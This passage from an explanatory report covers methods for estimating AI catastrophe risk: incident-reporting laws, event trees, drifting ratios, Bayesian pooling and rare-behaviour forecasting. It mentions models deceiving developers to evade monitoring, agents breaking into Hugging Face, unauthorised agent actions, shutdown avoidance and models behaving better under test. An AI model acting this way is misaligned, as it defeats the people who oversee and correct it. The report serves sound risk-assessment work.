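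Checking several signs raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing has changed and an analyst tests five independent signs at the 5% level, there is about a 23% chance that at least one will appear to have changed. The evidence is more convincing when several signs change together and in the same direction.

### What survivors cannot observe

People can only observe a past without human extinction, whether the risk was high or low. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who rely on past frequencies therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. Its examples are natural disasters such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby exploding stars.

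Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that a bias like survivorship bias arises because people can only observe a past they survived. The disagreement affects how much people can learn from having survived. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 1% or 20%. The chance of surviving ten years is about 90% in the first case and 11% in the second. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, ten years without extinction favour the lower risk by about 8 to 1. If observers must take their own survival as given, survival is certain under either risk, so the ten years favour neither.

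The selection effect applies only to events that leave nobody to observe them. An AI catastrophe that killed several thousand people would leave witnesses, so the fact that none has happened is still weak evidence against a very high risk of such events. How much evidence the absence of extinction provides depends on who is right about the selection effect.

Survivorship bias barely affects counts of precursors to extinction. If precursors occur independently and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction, survivors would undercount them by only 0.01%, because almost all precursors leave people alive to record them. Survivors could still compare the numbers of minor and serious harms, but they couldn't use that comparison to estimate how often a precursor leads to extinction.

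### What the reporting laws will supply

New laws will require companies to report some AI incidents, which should make records of serious harm more complete. But the laws mostly leave out minor incidents and near misses, so the reports will be of little help in testing whether the ratio has shifted.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "serious incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues list as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. Reports are due within 2 days for an infrastructure disruption, 10 for a death and 15 for other cases. The definition mainly covers harm that has already happened and does not include near misses.

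California's SB 53 uses a narrower category, the "critical safety incident", but it includes one kind of precursor. Developers of the most advanced models must report the following events:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
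- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

California requires frontier AI developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of the act tied the definition to much greater harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

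Under these definitions, the official count could miss the most informative precursors on record, the breaches of summer 2026. Anthropic's three breaches were probably not critical safety incidents under the wording of the California law, because they caused no known injury and the models were not deceiving Anthropic. The Hugging Face break-in would qualify only if the agents' behaviour met the law's deception test.

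EU reports will still support some useful comparisons. The European Commission's template has a field for the software version, so analysts could group incidents by system and perhaps by capability. It also has fields for when an incident began and when someone detected it, so analysts could calculate the time to detection. The reports will include both deaths and other serious harms. Analysts could calculate a ratio between the two, much as Dutch researchers did for workplace accidents, but it would leave out less serious incidents.

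Incident reports alone won't show exposure, meaning how often people used the system. Sidhu and colleagues compare the European, OECD and academic reporting templates on timelines, systems, causes and impact, and none of these headings covers exposure. They also ask whether one flaw that causes harm in many deployments counts as one incident or many. If regulators count such cases differently from year to year, the ratio will appear to change.

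Developers could fill much of the gap by publishing the number of runs for each model and reviewing a random sample of them for incidents of every severity. They would not have to report every minor failure, and the sample would not depend on what users or journalists found interesting. The sample would rarely contain a severe incident, so data on those would still have to come from the mandatory reports.

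Near misses will probably need a separate voluntary reporting system. Wei and Heim warn that companies are less likely to volunteer information to a regulator that can fine them for it. US aviation avoids this conflict because NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs its confidential reporting system. NASA can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. A similar system for AI would reveal new causes and near misses that were stopped only by luck, but a rise in reports could just mean that more people trusted it.

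## How can catastrophe risk be estimated if the ratio may be moving?

Companies and regulators have to make decisions about new AI models before enough severe incidents have occurred to show whether R has shifted. Analysts can estimate the risk in four main ways, which differ in what they assume will carry over from older systems to newer ones.

| Approach | Inputs | Steps | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
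| Event tree | Failure rate of each barrier with the current model | Multiply along each path, add the paths, repeat for each new model | Omits unknown paths, and barriers may fail together |
| Drifting ratio | The last estimate of R and a guess at how much R changes per generation | Widen the range for R with each generation | The guess largely determines the answer |
| Hierarchical model | Incident records from many systems | Estimate each system's q partly from its own record and partly from the others | A new generation may not resemble the old ones |
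| Tail extrapolation | One model's answers to a sample of queries | Fit a line to the most dangerous queries and extend it | Covers only that model and that kind of query |

The event tree is the best starting point because it shows which barriers a new model weakens. The other approaches mostly supply inputs for the tree or show how uncertain its result is.

### Recomputing q with an event tree

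In a short AI version of the nuclear event tree, the precursor is an unauthorised action by an agent. A catastrophe follows if the agent reaches a critical system (one that thousands of lives depend on) and defenders fail to contain it there. They are more likely to contain it if they detect it early. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions a year | 200 | 100 |
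| Chance that the agent reaches a critical system | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Chance that defenders fail to detect it early | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Chance that containment fails after early detection | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Chance that containment fails after late detection | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **q** | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| **R** | 21,000 | 1,900 |
| **Expected catastrophes a year** | 0.010 | 0.052 |

For the older model, q = 0.001 × (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.2). With the newer model, unauthorised actions halve, but R falls by a factor of 11, so expected catastrophes rise more than fivefold.

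Capability affects some branches more than others. A more capable agent is better at breaking into critical systems, although the access its operator grants may matter just as much. It may also hide its actions better or act too fast for people to respond, which would make detection and containment fail more often. Better AI monitors would make those failures less frequent. The number of unauthorised actions depends more on the agent's inclinations and how much people use it, so it can fall even while the risk at every other branch rises.

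Tests can supply values for most branches. Simulated networks show how often a model breaks into a protected system, planted violations show how often monitors catch them, and drills show how quickly staff can shut an agent down. An analyst can therefore update the tree before a new model causes any incidents.

Comparing generations is easier if the tree keeps the same shape. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (Ayoub, Kröger and Sornette, 2021) presents one generic model for each of the two main reactor designs, because plants' own risk models had become too different to compare. If a plant lacks a particular safety system, the analyst sets that system to "failed" and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Each of these simplified models still contains more than two million combinations of failures that end in core damage, so a tree with four branches is a rough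 simplification.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more detailed way to update a tree for each new AI model and applies it to cyberattacks by people who use AI. The expected damage is the number of attackers times the attempts each one makes times the chance that an attempt succeeds times the damage per success. For each step of an attack, experts estimate how likely an attacker would be to complete it using an AI model if a given benchmark task were the hardest one the model could solve. Repeating the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve. When a new model comes out, analysts can use its benchmark score to read new probabilities off the curve.

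Murray and colleagues chose benchmarks over incident reports partly because incidents with older models may not reveal how newer ones behave. Their method avoids assuming a constant R, but experts may need up to a month of part-time work to complete one risk model. Murray and colleagues also tried using language models in place of the experts, which is much faster. These estimates were consistent with each other, but that doesn't show they were right.

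The curve also ends at the hardest benchmark task. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates annual losses if attackers had an AI that solved the whole benchmark. A model far beyond that level would get the same estimate as one that barely reached it. This is already a problem, since OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

### Barriers that fail together

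Multiplying average probabilities underestimates the risk if the same capability helps an agent past several barriers. Suppose an attack has to get past four barriers, and analysts don't know whether a new model will get past each one 2% or 18% of the time. The average is 10%, so multiplying the averages gives 1 in 10,000. But if the model is either weak against all four barriers or strong against all four, the average chance of completing the attack is about 1 in 1,900, roughly five times as high.

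In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) consider this kind of dependence likely. A model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Yet their paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports that most current risk models assume independence. One reason is that modeling dependence takes a lot of work. A tree with five parameters has 10 pairs that could be linked, and a tree with ten has 45.

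Even a small weakness shared by two safety systems can account for most of the risk that both fail together. Separate reactor safety systems can fail at once because of, for example, a poor safety culture, and Ayoub and colleagues put such failures at between 0.02% and 2% of a system's failures. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. If 2% of their failures are shared, that rises to about once in 500,000. An AI monitor built on the same model as the agent it supervises could easily share more than 2% of its failures with that agent.

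*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends expressing uncertain risks in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as engineers do when they calculate the reliability of a power grid from its generators and breakers. Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can hide a shift in the ratio. If each band spans a factor of ten, tripling q would move it into a higher band only about half the time.

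### Paths that the tree omits

Jackson and colleagues say that many current methods may effectively give only a lower bound on risk, because trees leave out unknown paths. Murray and colleagues could have included a "leak" term, which stands for every unlisted route to the same outcome, but they set it to zero for simplicity.

Murray and colleagues also acknowledge that they favoured attacks that were common in the past. Experts had told them that AI might create new kinds of attack, including some in which an AI agent is the attacker. The team thought these would probably be a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. About seven months after their paper came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident did little lasting damage, so it doesn't refute their judgement about the size of the risk, but a kind of attack they had left out did occur within the year.

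The tree gives a misleading trend if the paths it omits account for a growing share of the risk. Suppose the listed paths cover 70% of the true risk for one generation of AI systems and 10% for the next. If the tree gives the same total for both, the true risk has risen sevenfold.

The best reply is that people can at least inspect a tree's assumptions. An analyst who keeps R constant also assumes that no new paths have appeared and that each barrier works as well as before, but doesn't have to write those assumptions down. Murray and colleagues tested whether inspection works by giving a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified, with written reasons. The expert objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and it is easier to notice that a number is wrong than that a branch is missing.

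A diagram of the barriers can help reviewers find gaps. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) uses a bow tie, a diagram with one critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In its example, the critical event is the loss of human control over a powerful AI agent. Barriers on the left, such as tests for anomalous behaviour and limits on computing power, reduce how often control is lost. Barriers on the right, such as internationally coordinated shutdowns, reduce the chance that a loss of control becomes a catastrophe. The short tree above covers only the right side, so it doesn't show why unauthorised actions happen.

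Checking a tree's final estimate against outcomes would mean waiting for the catastrophes it is meant to help prevent, but its earlier branches are easier to check. If a tree implies 20 break-ins a year at ordinary companies and investigators find 100, at least one of its assumptions is wrong.

Trees are also more reliable for ranking precautions than for estimating total risk. With the newer model, halving containment failures after late detection would cut q by 47%, while halving those after early detection would cut it by less than 4%. These percentages don't depend on the number of unauthorised actions or on the chance that an agent reaches a critical system, which may be the hardest numbers to estimate.

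### Letting the ratio drift

An analyst who has an old estimate of R but can't measure every barrier can allow R to drift between generations:

ln R (new generation) = ln R (old generation) + random change

Suppose the random change follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of ln 2. R is then equally likely to rise or fall, and has about a 68% chance of staying within a factor of two of its previous value. If the changes are independent, the standard deviation after *g* generations is ln 2 × √*g*. After four generations it is 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, so R has a 95% chance of being within a factor of e^(1.96 × 1.39), or about 15, of its starting value.

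The expected number of catastrophes rises too, even though R has no tendency to fall. If R is equally likely to halve or double, the catastrophe rate is equally likely to double or halve, so the expected rate is multiplied by 1.25, the average of 2 and ½. For the normal distribution used here, the expected rate grows by a factor of e^(*g*(ln 2)²/2). The table starts from an R of 10,000 and assumes 1,000 precursors a year.

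| Generations since the last estimate | 95% range for R | Expected catastrophes a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 2,600 to 39,000 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 1,500 to 68,000 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 660 to 151,000 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 210 to 470,000 | 0.68 |

After four generations, the expected catastrophe rate is 2.6 times the original. Dividing the number of precursors by the average R would give 0.038 catastrophes a year, almost seven times too low, because the average R also rises 2.6-fold.

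Much of the increase comes from unlikely but very bad cases. About 40% of the expected rate comes from the 5% of cases in which R has fallen roughly tenfold or more. Some of those cases involve several catastrophes a year, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year rises less steeply than the expected rate, from 10% to 17%.

A year without a catastrophe is therefore evidence against the worst cases. In this example, one such year after the fourth generation would lower the expected rate from 0.26 to about 0.15. The reduction applies only to that generation, and R may change again with the next model.

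This approach depends on how much R changes per generation, which nobody knows. With a standard deviation of ln 2, a change as large as the fourteenfold rise in the nuclear estimates would occur about once in 7,000 generations. Even if only part of that rise was real, a standard deviation of ln 2 is probably too small.

The changes may not be independent either. If companies give agents more access with every generation, R may fall each time. In the extreme case where the same random change repeats in all four generations, the 95% range spans a factor of about 230 in either direction instead of 15.

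### Borrowing data from other systems

A hierarchical Bayesian model estimates one system's risk from both its own record and the records of similar systems. It treats each system's q as a draw from a shared distribution, which it estimates from all the records. *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation* (Yang, Khan and Lye, 2013) applies such a model to oil spills, which are too rare for a simple count to give a good estimate. The paper reports that the hierarchical approach gives more consistent results than a conventional Bayesian one, in which the analyst fixes the starting distribution instead of treating it as uncertain.

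Analysts have also used accident records from the chemical industry in this way. *Operational risk assessment of chemical industries by exploiting accident databases* uses Bayesian methods to forecast the frequency, causes and consequences of incidents at particular plants. *Major accident modelling using spare data* combines records from different regions, operating conditions and industries.

A simplified example shows how borrowing works. Suppose records from similar oil platforms suggest that 1% of incidents become severe, and these records carry as much weight as 200 incidents at the platform in question. If that platform has 50 incidents, 2 of them severe, its own record gives 4%. The combined estimate is

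(2 + 2) / (200 + 50) = 1.6%

The first 2 is the number of severe incidents implied by the other platforms' records. If the platforms are similar, 1.6% is probably closer to the truth than 4%, which is based on only two severe incidents.

The same calculation can hide a change between AI generations. If 10% of a new model's incidents become severe, its first 50 incidents will include about 5 severe ones, and the combined estimate will be 2.8%. After 200 incidents, it will still be only 5.5%. A full hierarchical model gives older records more weight the more closely they agree with each other, so a long run of stable generations would make the estimate slower to reflect a sudden change.

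Borrowing is justified if the systems are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their names would not change what an analyst expects of them. That assumption may be reasonable for two oil platforms of the same design. But AI generations have an order, and an analyst who knows that one model is much more capable than another has a reason to expect its q to differ.

An analyst can try to solve this by making q depend on measured capability and treating only the remaining differences as exchangeable. But there are few generations to learn from. Suppose they estimate q for a less severe outcome in four generations, equally spaced in capability, and fit a straight line to its logarithm. If the scatter around the line is known to have a standard deviation of ln 2, the 95% range for the next generation spans a factor of about 9 in either direction. If the analyst has to estimate the standard deviation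 from the same four points and gets ln 2, the factor is more than 100.

Many companies use the same AI model, and their incident records are better candidates for pooling than records from different generations of models. Two hospitals that give one model the same access, for example, are more alike than two generations are. The hospitals' incidents are still not fully independent, because they may come from a shared flaw.

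However, pooling can't show how often AI incidents become catastrophes when none has done so yet. If the combined records contain 1,000 incidents and no catastrophes, the estimate of q is about 1 in 2,000 with Jeffreys's prior, as in the reactor example. With a prior that treats every value of q as equally likely, the estimate is twice as high, about 1 in 1,000.

### Extrapolating to one model's rarest behaviour

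A model may answer 1,000 test queries safely and still misbehave once millions of people use it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts such failures from the test queries that came closest to causing them.

Researchers can measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They can estimate this by asking the model the same question many times. They can also calculate the probability of one exact answer directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of its text. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one.

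Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They fit a straight line relating each of the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They then extend the line to forecast the score of the most dangerous query in a much larger set.

On this line, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the elicitation probability is 0.1% for the most dangerous query in 100 and 1% for the most dangerous in 1,000. Then −ln *p* has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to about 2.0, so the most dangerous query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 13% of the time.

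To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

Across all sample sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The largest misses mainly involved tiny probabilities, since the average gap between forecast and actual probability was under two percentage points.

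The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a standard curve to all the queries and not just the most dangerous ones, were too low 72% of the time. Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in up to 500,000 queries. With samples of 1,000, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. In another test, they varied the instructions given to the model and forecast whether it would choose to seek power or avoid being shut down. Those forecasts were more accurate, but the model only had to pick one of two answers to an artificial question, which may not reflect what an agent would do.

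These tests extended the line by at most about three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend it by six. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at larger scales, but nobody has tested it over that range.

Even if the line correctly predicts the risk from more queries to one model, that doesn't justify extending it to a stronger model. The line's slope and position depend on the model and the queries. More queries of the same kind sample the same distribution, but a new model has a different one. Suppose a successor has the same 0.1% risk on the most dangerous query in 100, but a 2% risk instead of 1% on the most dangerous in 1,000. The forecast for the most dangerous query in 100,000 then rises from 13% to 29%. Developers can't derive the new line from the old one, but they can find it by testing the successor.

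Even with one model, the test queries must resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they differ, for example because attackers learn from failed attempts or because people start using the model for new tasks. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would create the same problem.

The method also forecasts how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm follows. It is therefore most useful for estimating the first row of an event tree, the number of unauthorised actions. An analyst still needs estimates for the other branches to calculate a catastrophe rate.

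### How insurers and regulators use these estimates

Insurers can adjust premiums to a customer's risk, require safety measures and monitoring, leave part of each loss with the customer, or refuse cover. Trout writes that policies typically exclude the kinds of catastrophic AI risk he wants insurers to cover. An insurer that excludes those risks does not need to estimate q for them. He proposes a specialised insurer, ideally owned by the AI developers it covers, which would have to estimate catastrophe risk.

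Such an insurer could limit the effect of a drifting ratio by repricing every year. With the drift assumed above, one generation adds about 27% to the expected rate, compared with 161% for four. But if developers release several generations a year, the insurer would need to change the price during the policy or restrict which models it covers.

Competition could also push premiums too low. Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to gain market share. When reasonable estimates of R differ by a factor of 15, the insurer with the most optimistic estimate can offer the lowest premium, and may not discover for years that it was too low.

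Regulators in older industries use numerical estimates of risk. Ayoub and colleagues report that nuclear regulators around the world use precursor analysis to monitor how plants' risk changes over time. The US aviation regulator requires that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours. It would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure to show this with 95% confidence from experience alone, so the safety case for a new aircraft has to rely largely on models of its parts.

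AI rules don't yet set a comparable limit on q or R. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the most advanced models should estimate and model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define those methods. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by outcome, as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It requires developers to assess that risk but largely lets them choose the method. AI companies' own safety frameworks mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, not for how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

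A regulator could use current risk models to decide which precautions to require first, because a model that omits some paths to catastrophe may still rank precautions correctly. Enforcing a limit on catastrophe risk would be harder. Jackson and colleagues argue that enforcement calls for conservative, upper-bound estimates, but many of today's methods produce lower bounds.
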